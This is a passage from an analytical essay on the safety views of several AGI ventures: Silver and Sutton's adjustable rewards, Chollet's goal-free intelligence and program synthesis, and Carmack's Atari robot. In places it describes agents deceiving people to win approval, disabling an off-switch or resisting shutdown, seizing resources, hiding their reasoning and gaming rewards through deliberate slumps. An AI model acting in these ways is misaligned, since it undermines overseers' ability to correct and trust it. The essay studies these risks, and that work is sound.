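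In an earlier paper, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising a single reward might be enough to produce general intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. But an agent that maximises a single fixed reward is hard to steer. To address this, Silver and Sutton propose in the 2025 essay that the reward function itself be a neural network. It would combine signals from the world to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would keep adjusting it.

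One of their examples is a user who asks a health agent to "improve my fitness". The reward function might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. In a simple version,

reward = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (extra sleep) + w₃ × (extra steps)

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each signal counts. Suppose all three weights start at 1 and the agent is choosing between two programmes, with these invented results:

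| | Hard runs at dawn | Evening walks and a fixed bedtime |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 3 | 2 |
| Extra sleep (hours per night) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Extra steps (thousands per day) | 6 | 3 |
| Reward with weights 1, 1 and 1 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Reward with weights 1, 4 and 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

The agent recommends the runs. After two weeks the user is exhausted and reports low satisfaction. This report changes the weights in the sum rather than adding a fourth signal. Sleep now counts for more and steps for less, so the agent switches to the walks.

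Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation, because there are two quantities to improve, one inside the other. If φ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function (here the three weights), then:

- for a given φ, the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward;
- the system looks for the φ whose resulting behaviour gets the best feedback from the user.

The agent can learn from thousands of heart-rate readings and needs only occasional feedback from the user. This also lets people correct a bad reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that, in the case of Bostrom's paperclip machine, signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

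LeCun's 2022 design does nearly the reverse. He protects the intrinsic cost from change because he fears that a machine might rewrite it to make itself comfortable, whereas Silver and Sutton let the reward change because they expect the first version to be wrong. Both problems are real, and solving one tends to worsen the other, since an agent might influence the reward through the same channel people use to correct it. Silver and Sutton say that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. If so, Bengio's worry about systems that learn to win approval by deception also applies.

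The proposal also suits a fitness assistant better than the superlearner, because the assistant has a user who can complain. An agent that learns in a simulated world without human data has no users, so its developers would have to give the feedback themselves or simulate people to give it. Huang and Lin call the essay the company's "north star" but do not mention the adjustable reward.

### The risks Silver and Sutton accept

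Silver and Sutton write that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks" and that a safe transition will require more research. They do not claim that this approach is safer overall. Apart from job losses and misuse, they have two main concerns.

An agent that works towards a distant goal for months gives people fewer chances to step in. An agent that operates a laboratory, one of the uses Silver and Sutton have in mind, may take thousands of actions between inspections. Some of these may look pointless or even harmful at the time because they serve a much later result. Silver and Sutton regard this patience as a strength, but it also means that an inspector cannot judge a single action without knowing what the agent is working towards.

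People may also be unable to follow the agent's thinking. Developers can read the reasoning that current language models write out, though it is an imperfect guide to what the models are computing. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to find more efficient ones. AlphaProof already proves theorems in a way quite unlike a mathematician's. If a superlearner invented its own form of reasoning, its developers would lose written reasoning as a source of warning and would have to rely more on observing the agent's behavior.

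But Silver and Sutton expect that an agent will cope better with changes in the world if it keeps learning. A fixed system may go on doing the wrong thing after a pandemic or a hardware failure, while a learning agent could adjust. They add that it could notice when its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change what it does. It would have a reason to do so only if its reward fell when people were distressed.

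They also expect physical experiments to slow progress, which might provide a "natural brake" on AI that improves itself. A new drug, for example, still needs years of trials, however quickly an AI designs it. This is plausible for medicine and materials but less reassuring for a company that trains its agents in simulation, because a simulator can run much faster than the world it copies, and a fast computer can run many copies at once. Improving the learning method doesn't require a laboratory either. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes Oh's appointment as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research.

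### Watching the agent in simulation

In the WIRED interview, Silver argued that simulation helps with safety because developers can see how an agent treats other agents, including less intelligent ones, before it acts in the real world. Its treatment of less intelligent agents matters because people would be in their position if Ineffable succeeded.

Silver has not published a test of this kind, but developers could build one by putting the superlearner in a simulated valley with slower agents that depend on the same water. They could make water scarce, give the slower agents something useful to trade, or give them a switch that turns the superlearner off. In each version, they would record whether the superlearner shared the water, bargained for it, took it or disabled the switch. Nobody would get hurt, and developers could run each version thousands of times, which no one can do with a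 real society.

If the agent harmed nobody in n independent simulated runs, its developers could be 95 percent confident that its true rate of harm in such situations was below about 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 runs. If a company reported this figure and let outsiders repeat the runs, that would be much better evidence than a founder's assurance. However, the figure would apply only to situations like those in the simulator, and it would help only if the agent treated real people as it treated simulated ones.

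Some of Ineffable's staff know how to build simulated worlds with many agents. Wojciech Czarnecki, who oversees its science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in the video game *Quake III Arena*, Kahn reports. Those agents learned to cooperate with their teammates because cooperation helped them win, but they had no such reason to be considerate to their opponents. AlphaZero likewise plays only to beat a weaker opponent. How an agent treats weaker agents in a simulation will therefore depend heavily on what its developers reward, and if it is kind because kindness earns points, its behavior shows only that it pursues reward.

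Sutton is sceptical of simulation for a different reason. At his new company, Oak Lab, he argues that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. (He has also said in talks that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity, which he and Silver don't discuss in their essay.) If he is right about simulators, passing Silver's test once would not be enough. A superlearner is supposed to keep learning indefinitely, so the agent that passed in the valley would have changed somewhat after a year in the world. Its developers would need to keep testing it, perhaps by periodically copying its current version back into the simulator.

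### Would it help to leave out human behaviour?

Silver's investors have suggested that a system which has not learned from human behaviour may be easier to align. Nobody has a superlearner to test this claim on.

Training an agent without human text may have some safety benefits. The text used to train language models is full of lies, threats, flattery and stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns to produce it. An agent that had never seen such text could not copy it. It also would not have read about safety tests, so it might be less likely to recognise one.

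A system can learn to mislead without human examples. Silver and Sutton list poker among the games that programs have mastered through self-play, and a good poker program bluffs because bluffing wins money. A drive to dominate, which LeCun attributes to evolution in hierarchical species, could arise the same way. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, who invested in Ineffable for the venture firm EQT Ventures, compare the superlearner with evolution, which they describe as "Agents acting in the world, with survival as the feedback." They mean this as a reason to expect great intelligence from the superlearner. But if LeCun is right about where the drive to dominate comes from, a simulated world in which agents compete for resources could produce it, even though he says engineers can simply leave it out.

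A superlearner would also lack the useful information in human writing, such as descriptions of what people consider cruel, unfair or rude. Language models are trained on many such descriptions, so their developers can use these concepts in a one-sentence instruction. The developers of a superlearner would have to convey them through rewards and experience.

### The founder's character and his pledge

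Lightspeed, which led the first funding round with Sequoia, bases its case for safety on Silver himself. Under the heading "Building this, safely", its partners write that the course of AI depends heavily on who builds it, and that Silver has thought carefully about what it means to release such systems. They do not describe a safeguard. Index Ventures, another investor, says in *The Superlearner* that it "pushed hard on governance, on culture" and on Silver's long-term plans, and was satisfied with his answers, but it does not say what they were. The British government has also bought a stake through its Sovereign AI fund. In the fund's August 2026 announcement (Sovereign AI, 2026), ministers talk about British leadership in AI and do not mention safety.

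These people have met Silver, so their opinion of him carries some weight, but they also own part of his company. Even a careful founder can lose control of his company or be wrong about his own system.

Silver has promised to give away all the money he makes from his shares in Ineffable. He will do this through Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate what they earn from their companies. Tech.eu calls it the largest pledge in the charity's history and expects it to come to several billion dollars, though the shares will be worth that much only if the company does well.

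The pledge is decent evidence about his motives. People often suspect AI founders of playing down the danger because they stand to become very rich, and Silver has largely given up that reward. He still has reasons to hurry. He has spent two decades on reinforcement learning and would surely like to be the person who proves it right. A higher share price would also mean more money for the causes he cares about, and his investors have made no similar pledge.

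The pledge also doesn't affect how anyone builds or tests the superlearner. Silver could keep it in full and still release an agent that nobody had examined. Founders Pledge's profile of him doesn't give the pledge's terms, so it is unclear whether any of the money is meant for safety research. If it is, most of it may come too late to help with the superlearner, because Silver will have billions to give only once investors think his method works.

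## François Chollet and Ndea: intelligence as a tool without goals

François Chollet thinks that intelligence by itself is not dangerous. He gave a podcast interview, MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), in November 2024, two months before he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea. According to the programme notes, he called intelligence a tool for turning information into useful models and said that what matters is how people use it. Chollet thinks a machine can be highly intelligent without having any goals, whereas LeCun would give it the right ones.

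### What the founders have said about danger

Chollet has worried more about manipulation than about extinction. In 2018 he wrote that social media companies know enough about people to build psychological models of them, and also control much of what they read. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* quotes his warning that an AI that could observe someone's mental state and act on it in a continuous loop could "hijack our beliefs and behavior". In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said the real risk was mass psychological control and dismissed the idea of a Terminator-style singularity, according to an automated summary by Summify.

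He was describing a danger from fairly simple software that serves a company's objective, so he accepts that a tool can do a lot of harm without having goals of its own.

In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving the ARC puzzles. Chollet said on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that the purpose of ARC was to speed up progress towards AGI. Knoop has mostly talked about AGI's benefits. At Ndea's launch in January 2025 he said AGI would let people "metaphorically time-travel into the future" and make discoveries that might otherwise take centuries, according to SiliconANGLE's *François Chollet reveals he's leading a new startup* (2025). Neither founder mentioned catastrophic risk in the launch statements SiliconANGLE quoted.

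### A definition with no goals in it

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects to measuring skill, the usual way of applying such definitions, because developers can give a system almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things, whereas a chess program may be able to do nothing else, and its skill is evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

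Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form, its score on one task is

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has seen of the task since. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what that experience prepared the system for. The full formula averages over many tasks and weights each by how much the evaluator values it.

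Chollet's measure of intelligence has no term for a learner's goals, so two machines with very different goals can get the same score. Suppose two machines learn an unfamiliar card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with 20 units of useful knowledge and reach a skill of 0.9 after 10 units of experience, so each scores 0.9 × 0.6 / (20 + 10) = 0.018. One learned the game because someone asked it to, and now sits idle. The other learned it to win money for more computers, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. If the first machine had needed 1,000 units of experience, its score would have dropped to about 0.0005, but it would still have had no goals of its own.

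Other researchers read the definition the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds that Chollet's does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can acquire skill on a fixed benchmark without doing anything to keep itself in existence. Its proposed measure of biological intelligence therefore multiplies skill gained per unit of cost by a score for viability, roughly how well the system maintains itself.

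However, an AGI could have goals and still meet Chollet's definition, just as the tycoon is as intelligent as the clerk. The definition shows that AGI could lack goals, but leaves open whether the first one built will. Chollet and Knoop's ARC Prize also defines AGI a little more broadly than Chollet's paper defines intelligence. Its definition, quoted in a discussion that toby started on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems".

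### From a tool to an inventor

If intelligence is only a tool, a machine is dangerous only if somebody also gives it goals to pursue over time and enough autonomy to act on them without asking. A program synthesiser could be intelligent without either. It takes a few examples, returns a program that explains them and stops. Because it has no ongoing project that a shutdown would interrupt, it has no reason to resist one.

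This is close to Bengio's Scientist AI, which would also explain things without pursuing goals. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler makes a similar case on a larger scale. He expects that people could get very broad abilities from a collection of AI services and would have little need for a single self-modifying agent.

Ndea wants to build something more independent than a synthesiser that works only when given examples. Its mission statement in Y Combinator's directory calls for AI "capable of independent invention and discovery" and describes a factory that would invent things and commercialise them. SiliconANGLE reported that Knoop wants the system to invent and adapt autonomously.

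Suppose a customer asks for a battery that charges twice as fast. A clerk would suggest a material and wait for a chemist to test it. An independent inventor would choose the materials, order them, notice that the laboratory was too slow and try to book a bigger one. Getting the bigger laboratory is a subgoal that nobody asked for. Bengio warns in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that autonomy can arise in this way. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that powerful AGI agents must have autonomy and self-motivation, even if they exist only to serve people, and that this will make them capable of dangerous behaviour.

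"Necessarily" is too strong, because a chemist could approve each step of the battery project and the customer would still get most of the benefit of the machine's intelligence. On his website, Chollet equates general intelligence with "autonomous abstraction" (Chollet), which means forming concepts without help, and a machine could do that without choosing its own goals.

But approval takes time, and a factory for inventions will be under pressure to work faster. Adding goals is also easy. A programmer can write a short loop that gets the next step towards a goal from the tool, carries it out and feeds back the result, which is roughly how developers turn language models into agents. If Ndea sold a tool without goals, a customer could turn it into an agent within hours. Chollet's separation of intelligence from goals is sound in principle, but it would last only as long as everyone with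 access to the tool wanted to keep it.

### The 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a smarter successor, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chollet argued against this idea in a 2017 essay, part of which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay also circulated with "impossibility" in its title.

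He starts by denying that general intelligence exists. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he argues that a mind suits a particular situation, and that the human brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes that move. He also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method beats blind search when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that nothing useful about the limits of AI follows from this trivial fact. Real problems have regularities that a learner can exploit, and a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in this universe, as the forum post *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that people solve much more general problems than octopuses do, which is why only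 people have walked on the Moon. The denial of general intelligence is the weakest premise in Chollet's essay, and his 2019 definition avoids the difficulty by measuring intelligence over a chosen range of tasks.

He then argues that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can achieve. People with extremely high measured intelligence rarely have equally extraordinary careers, so he concludes that a better brain in the same surroundings would make little difference. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. The comparison is also a poor guide to machines, because a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow, while a brilliant person has only one body and one working life.

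A related premise is that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, which locates it largely in civilisation. On this account, no individual designs a better mind than their own, though a whole society might do it over generations. This is a good reason to doubt that an isolated machine could improve itself without limit, but it is less persuasive about a machine that can read everything people have published and share the work among thousands of copies of itself.

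Chollet's last and best premise is that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. He told Fridman that people need not speculate about such systems because science already is one. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which speed up further discoveries. Yet he estimates that science produces significant results at a steady rate, even though the resources it consumes have grown exponentially.

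A simple equation shows what this premise has to establish. Let I be a system's ability to do research and D(I) the difficulty of the next improvement once it has reached that ability:

rate of improvement = c × I / D(I)

where c is a constant. If the difficulty never changes, I grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and progress is linear, which is what Chollet expects. If it rises more slowly than I, progress speeds up. Science offers some evidence about D, but it comes from human researchers, and "steady" depends on how one rates the importance of discoveries. The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a fuller academic case that bottlenecks and increasingly scarce good ideas make an explosion unlikely.

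The essay is about the speed of progress, and people still cite it when they argue about how much warning there would be. It offers little reassurance about AGI that arrives slowly but is badly controlled. It also fits awkwardly with Chollet's statement at Ndea's launch that the company had a small but real chance of creating AI that could keep improving "with no bottlenecks in sight", according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Perhaps he meant only the learning method, and still expects slow experiments to limit science as a whole. But if the method has no bottleneck, the essay's best argument no longer applies to it.

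### Reading the program

Apart from the question of goals, program synthesis might make AI safer because people can read what the system produces. In a passage reproduced in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet says that adapting to something new takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program for the task.

Here is a small invented puzzle in the style of ARC. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is a black cell.

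```
Example 1               Example 2

R . .      . . B        R R .      . B B
R R .  ->  . B B        R . .  ->  . . B
R . .      . . B        . . .      . . .
```

Suppose the system knows four operations: flip left to right, flip top to bottom, rotate by a quarter turn, and repaint red cells blue. It tries the shortest programs first. All four one-step programs fail, because the shape has to change both position and colour. There are 16 two-step programs, and two of them fit the examples. They are the same two steps in either order:

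1. Flip the grid left to right.
2. Repaint every red cell blue.

A neural network could shorten the search by noticing the change of colour and suggesting programs that repaint something.

A person can work out from these two lines what the program will do to any grid. Before anyone ran it on a new puzzle with a red border, a reader could see that it would repaint the border too, and could ask whether the puzzle's author wanted this. The reader can also see that the program has no exceptions. To behave differently under observation, for example, it would need an instruction to check for observers. Since none of the four operations can open a file or send a message, no combination of them can either. A neural network might solve the same puzzle, but nobody could rule out an exception by reading its parameters.

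Ndea does not present this as a safety benefit. Its mission statement mentions neither safety nor inspection. In March 2026 Chollet gave an interview about the company's plan for very concise "symbolic models". Summify's summary of the interview lists their advantages as less training data, more efficient operation and better generalisation. Ndea calls the method "Symbolic Descent" and described it in April as an alternative to deep learning itself.

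Programs get harder to read as they grow. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million routes through a program, and no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially if they restrict the language. Synthesisers may also build up their own vocabulary of functions. DreamCoder, a system whose lead author appeared on Ndea's podcast in April, saves useful pieces of its programs as new functions and builds more functions from them. A five-line program could then stand for thousands of instructions, hidden behind function names that mean nothing to a human reader.

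The network that guides the search creates a different problem. A finished program's origin matters little if somebody can check the program, but examples often fit several programs. With only Example 1, rotating the grid by a half turn and repainting it would also work, because that shape looks the same upside down. A network with a learned preference for half turns could then lead the system to the wrong program, and nobody could read the reason for the preference. Programs that deal with photographs will probably also need a network to recognise what is in them. "Stop if a person is near" is a clear instruction, but it works only if the network recognises people.

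Language models are also somewhat readable, because they write out reasoning. A commenter in the discussion that toby started thinks agents built on them have a "strong natural transparency". Synthesised programs still have an advantage, because the computer runs exactly the program that a person has read.

### Regulation

Chollet discussed a framework for AI regulation in the MLST interview, but Ndea takes no position on any law in its mission statement. In 2018, he proposed countering manipulation by giving users full control over the objectives of the algorithms that choose what they see. A legislature could turn that into a rule for social media fairly easily. It would work less well for AGI, because a user with full control might want to do something terrible, and the developer would then need the power to refuse.

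SiliconANGLE also quotes Chollet as saying at Ndea's launch that "the world deserves every possible direct, unique attempt to build AGI". Anyone who believes this would find it hard to support a pause, or a licensing system that kept small laboratories out, though Chollet was not commenting on a particular bill.

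## John Carmack and Keen Technologies: build first, settle safety later

Chollet thinks a machine can be intelligent without goals, but John Carmack wants to build one that has them. He hopes it will keep learning for as long as it runs and work beside people as a colleague. In an August 2022 interview, he explained at length his view that it is too early to work on making such a machine safe. Since then, he has said little in public about risk, and Keen Technologies has published research on a robot that plays old video games.

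### The 2022 interview and the "Mad Science" tweet

Carmack gave the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *John Carmack*, in the week he agreed terms for outside investment in Keen. Fridman suggested that an AI should be free to walk away from people who treat it badly. Carmack replied that he found it disturbing when people were mean to robots, but that people becoming emotionally attached to simple AI systems might be more dangerous. He said he stayed away from discussions of AI ethics "or even really thinking about it".

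He called the work "premature" for a reason that also covered safety. He did not expect AI to improve suddenly, and thought people would have time for these debates "when we know the shape of what we're debating". He acknowledged the opposing argument, that societies are slow to agree on anything and so need to start early, and said "maybe that's true", but he would not put any of his own money into it.

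He also said people should "really start talking about" safety and ethics once an AI could learn in a roughly human way, at the level of a toddler with a learning disability.

Carmack announced the funding later that month and tweeted that his mission was "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science", according to Fortune's *John Carmack leaves Meta as investors doubt metaverse push by Mark Zuckerberg* (2022). The reckless-sounding slogan was a joke about a small, speculative research company. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) reports that he also tweeted that he could have written the $20 million cheque himself, but that other people's money would make him more disciplined.

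An opinion article in Salon took the slogan more seriously. It combined the slogan with the remark about ethics and concluded that Carmack cared too little about the dangers to be trusted with human-level AI. The article quoted him on avoiding discussions of ethics but left out his reason and his toddler condition, which made him sound more careless than he was. It argued more convincingly that a democratic society should not let technology executives decide humanity's future by themselves. Under Carmack's plan, the people building the toddler would probably be the first to know that it existed, and they would have no obligation to tell anyone. Carmack does not appear to have replied.

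### What he has said since

In 2023 Carmack estimated a 60 percent chance of "signs of life" by 2030 and a 95 percent chance by 2050. He meant a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious. The interviewer in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* asked him what was wrong with humans doing human tasks, but did not ask about safety. Carmack answered by comparing AI to population growth and immigration. He said the world is far better with eight billion people than it was with 50 million, and that "welcoming artificial beings" would speed up progress again. He imagined companies renting five copies of an AI worker called Frank and ten of one called Amy, as they now rent computing power.

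The comparison assumes that Frank and Amy will want roughly what people want. Immigrants already need food, friends and safety, and they understand why others do too. Somebody would have to give an artificial worker such concerns, or find another way to make it behave well.

Carmack also called AGI "essentially inevitable" and said his talent was for making inevitable things happen sooner. If AGI is inevitable, his work does not create a new danger, but it could make the danger arrive sooner and leave people less time to prepare.

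Carmack's partnership with Richard Sutton, announced that September, did not lead either man to say more about risk. Sutton brought a research plan for long-lived agents that learn to predict and control what they sense in a world much more complex than themselves. In Amii's announcement, Sutton speaks of creating "an artificial mind", and neither man mentions safety. Sutton left in July 2026 for what he said were scientific reasons. Constantin reports that he praised Carmack but wanted to take "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", and that he thought current deep learning needed a thorough reworking.

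In 2025 Carmack defended AI tools during an argument over AI-made video game demos, which the Techdirt article *John Carmack* covered. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Carmack compared the tools to earlier progress in software, which had made his own first skills obsolete. He expected AI to help the best developers, let smaller teams do more and bring in new kinds of creators. This view about jobs does not settle whether people could control an AGI.

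The public evidence on that question is therefore limited and old. The Fridman interview came out almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Carmack does not appear to have said publicly whether he has changed his mind since.

### The case for waiting

Carmack has never set out his reasons for waiting as a single argument, but they fit together. He expects the first AGI to be childlike because he thinks its program will be short. In 2022 he guessed that fewer than six important ideas were missing, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope, and that the finished program would be tens of thousands of lines long. By his count, a web browser has 20 to 30 million lines. Running the AGI program would produce something that could learn but knew almost nothing. He told Dallas Innovates that it would be "not Einstein" and unable even to multiply.

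Engineers and developmental psychologists would then educate the toddler-level AI. Unlike parents, they could save its state before a lesson and restore it if the lesson went badly, or teach two copies in different ways and keep the better result. Carmack gave these abilities as reasons to expect fast progress after the toddler stage, but they would also help with safety. If a copy learned to lie to them, the teachers could go back through its saved states to find which lesson had taught it to.

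He also expects the first AGI to be expensive and hard to move. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it would probably need thousands of graphics processors and perhaps cost $1,000 an hour to run. Data centres take years to build, and the software would be fitted so closely to particular chips and the connections between them that it could not simply copy itself onto other machines. It might spread itself over a million phones, but he estimated that the slow connections would make it about a thousand times slower, so a one-second thought would take 17 minutes. He dismissed the idea of an AI taking over the world "in an instant", because even a perfect hacker can open new network connections only at a limited rate.

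If all this is right, people would see AGI before it was powerful and could study a real system instead of guessing. Guesses about future technology often go wrong. Someone working on AI safety in the 1980s would probably have planned for programs made of hand-written rules, and little of that work would help with a neural network. In a 2021 tweet that Willison quotes, Carmack made a similar point about ordinary software, saying that designing for future requirements rarely "turns out net-positive". That rule works well when a programmer can easily add the missing part later, but less well when the first failure does serious damage.

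The hardware argument is good, but it rules out only a very fast takeover. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to copy themselves around the world to do harm. Carmack also told Fridman that the whole program for AGI would fit on a thumb drive, where anyone could steal it, though the thief would still need a data centre and a way to educate the system. He added that the big laboratories can reproduce one another's work within a month or two. The plan to wait therefore depends on people being able to recognise the toddler stage and having enough time to act before it ends.

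Carmack told Fridman that "we will be in control of the reward signals", but also that one of the missing ideas might be the master reward, which would sit above the rewards for particular tasks and produce curiosity and goals. If so, Keen could not wait until the toddler existed to decide what an AGI should want, because it would need an answer in order to build the toddler.

### A robot that plays Atari

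In 2022 Carmack thought robots were a distraction from AGI. His years of building rockets had taught him that physical parts break, and he said he would almost dismiss any competitor who made a physical body central to its AGI work. His team of six researchers had nonetheless built a robot by May 2025, when he spoke at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Canada.

Carmack's original plan was more ambitious. According to his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, he wanted an agent to wander along an endless wall of television programmes and games, moving to whatever interested it. He gave this up because agents still could not cope with a handful of Atari games from around 1980. Researchers usually score an agent on a game after 200 million frames of practice, which is more than a month of continuous play, while a student can learn the same game in about an hour.

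The simulated versions of these games are also unrealistic because they stop and wait for the agent's next move. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises Carmack's answer, a robot that plays a real console by watching the screen and moving the joystick.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, describe a later version that anyone can build for under $1,000. Carmack and Sutton are among the five authors. A camera films a small screen, a desktop computer chooses one of 18 joystick commands, and three motors push the joystick and its button. The agent learns from the score, using a neural network that looks at the picture and its own recent actions and estimates the total future reward, Q, of a possible next action. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. After a further n steps it compares Q with

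target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ′

where the r terms are the rewards it actually received, γ is the usual discount on later rewards, and Q′ is an estimate of everything after step n, made by an older copy of the network. Training adjusts the network to reduce (target − Q)². If the agent expected 10 points from moving left and the target comes out at 4, it will value that move less next time.

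The researchers tried this on six games, with four or five runs of each. The agent learned to play during about 145 hours of practice, and nobody had to step in.

Carmack wrote that the hardest part of the earlier version was reading the score from the screen, and his team worried that its score readers would fail in front of the audience. This matters for safety because an agent that trains on a misread score learns to do the wrong thing. Keen's later version avoids the problem with a custom device that runs the game and displays the reward as a pattern the camera can read easily. A household robot or a scientific agent would have no such device, and often no score at all, so Silver and Sutton's plan to take rewards from measurements of the world may run into the same problem.

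### Delay, forgetting and transfer

About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time the network takes to choose a move. That is close to human reaction time, but at 60 frames a second, the ball in *Breakout* moves for ten frames before the paddle reacts. Carmack reported that older learning methods get gradually worse with such delays, while many of the best recent ones fail badly because their predictions assume that each action takes effect at once. Programmers can build the delay into the prediction by hand, but he regards this as avoiding the problem.

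Forgetting is a more serious weakness. When an agent learns one game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first, it plays almost at random. It relearns the game faster, so some knowledge survives, but Carmack called the result "unacceptable". Each adjustment to a neural network slightly changes nearly everything in it, and over billions of steps these small changes destroy old skills.

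Agents are also poor at using what they learned in one game to play another. Carmack pointed to Gato, a DeepMind system that learned many games in parallel. Learning a new game was then harder for it than starting from scratch would have been. He proposed a test in which an agent plays a series of games in rotation and only the scores from the last round count. To do well, the agent would have to learn quickly, remember old games and apply its experience to new ones.

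Javed and colleagues found that agents trained on one robot could play much worse on another because of small differences between the two. They concluded that agents should keep adapting on the robots they control. That would improve their play, but the agents, like Silver's superlearner, would keep changing after their developers had tested them.

These failures also matter for Carmack's plan to educate a toddler-like AI. He imagined a child psychologist teaching it with praise and disapproval. But an agent that forgets *Ms. Pac-Man* after a week of other games might also forget that it must not deceive people, and one that cannot apply a skill to a new game might not apply a moral lesson to a new situation. Keen's research on memory and transfer could help make such an education possible, though the company presents it only as research towards AGI.

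Carmack has already dealt with a small safety problem as ordinary design work. He wanted to reward an agent for improving its scores, so that it would choose which games to practise, but he noticed that such an agent might gain by playing badly and then playing well. If it can score 100 and its reward is the rise since its last attempt, it can earn 90 points again and again by dropping to 10 and climbing back. He solved this by comparing each result with the agent's best past average, so that a deliberate slump earns nothing. This supports his belief that people find such problems more easily when they are working on a real system. It also shows that the problems can arise long before the system is anything like a toddler.

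### How dangerous is the present work?

The Atari robot is harmless. Its agent can choose among 18 joystick commands, none of which sends a message or runs a program, and it has damaged only its own equipment, wearing out motor gears and a joystick during development. The team replaced the weak parts, smoothed the robot's movements and added what the paper calls a safety mechanism. If a motor draws too much current, separate software stops the motor for a thousandth of a second, whatever the agent has commanded. This works much like one of LeCun's guardrails, with a fixed limit on something a sensor can measure, but it protects the motors and has nothing to do with controlling a more capable agent.

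The work is a long way from AGI by Carmack's own standard. He wrote in 2025 that no system could yet do some of the basic things that cats and dogs do. Sutton has since left the company, as has Khurram Javed, who designed the robot's joystick mechanism.

It is harder to say how long the remaining progress will take. If Carmack is right that only a few short ideas are missing, one of them could suddenly turn a poor game player into a good general learner. The first dangerous use of such an idea might also happen at another company. A published solution to forgetting would help every laboratory that builds language models, and Carmack said in 2025 that he was "at least a little wary" that such models might take over the kind of learning he studies. A language model that gained this ability could already program.

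## Smaller ventures that present a different design as the safer one

Some smaller ventures offer safety as a reason to prefer their design, whereas Carmack would leave safety until he has a childlike AGI to study. Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit, copies the part of the brain that models the world and leaves out the parts behind fear and aggression. VERSES, a Canadian company, bases its systems on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things perceive and act. Emmett Shear's Softmax wants agents to learn to care about the groups they belong to.

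### The Thousand Brains Project: a map without motives

Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and later co-founded the neuroscience company Numenta. The Thousand Brains Project began there and became independent in January 2025 with seven full-time staff, according to Business Wire. Viviane Clay directs it, and Hawkins is an adviser and board member.

The project builds on an idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. He noticed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same circuitry whether it handles sight, touch or language, and suggested that it repeats one basic unit, a column about the size of a grain of rice. In an early 2025 podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins said a human brain has about 150,000 columns. Clay's team writes software versions of the column, called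 learning modules, and connects them to cameras or touch sensors.

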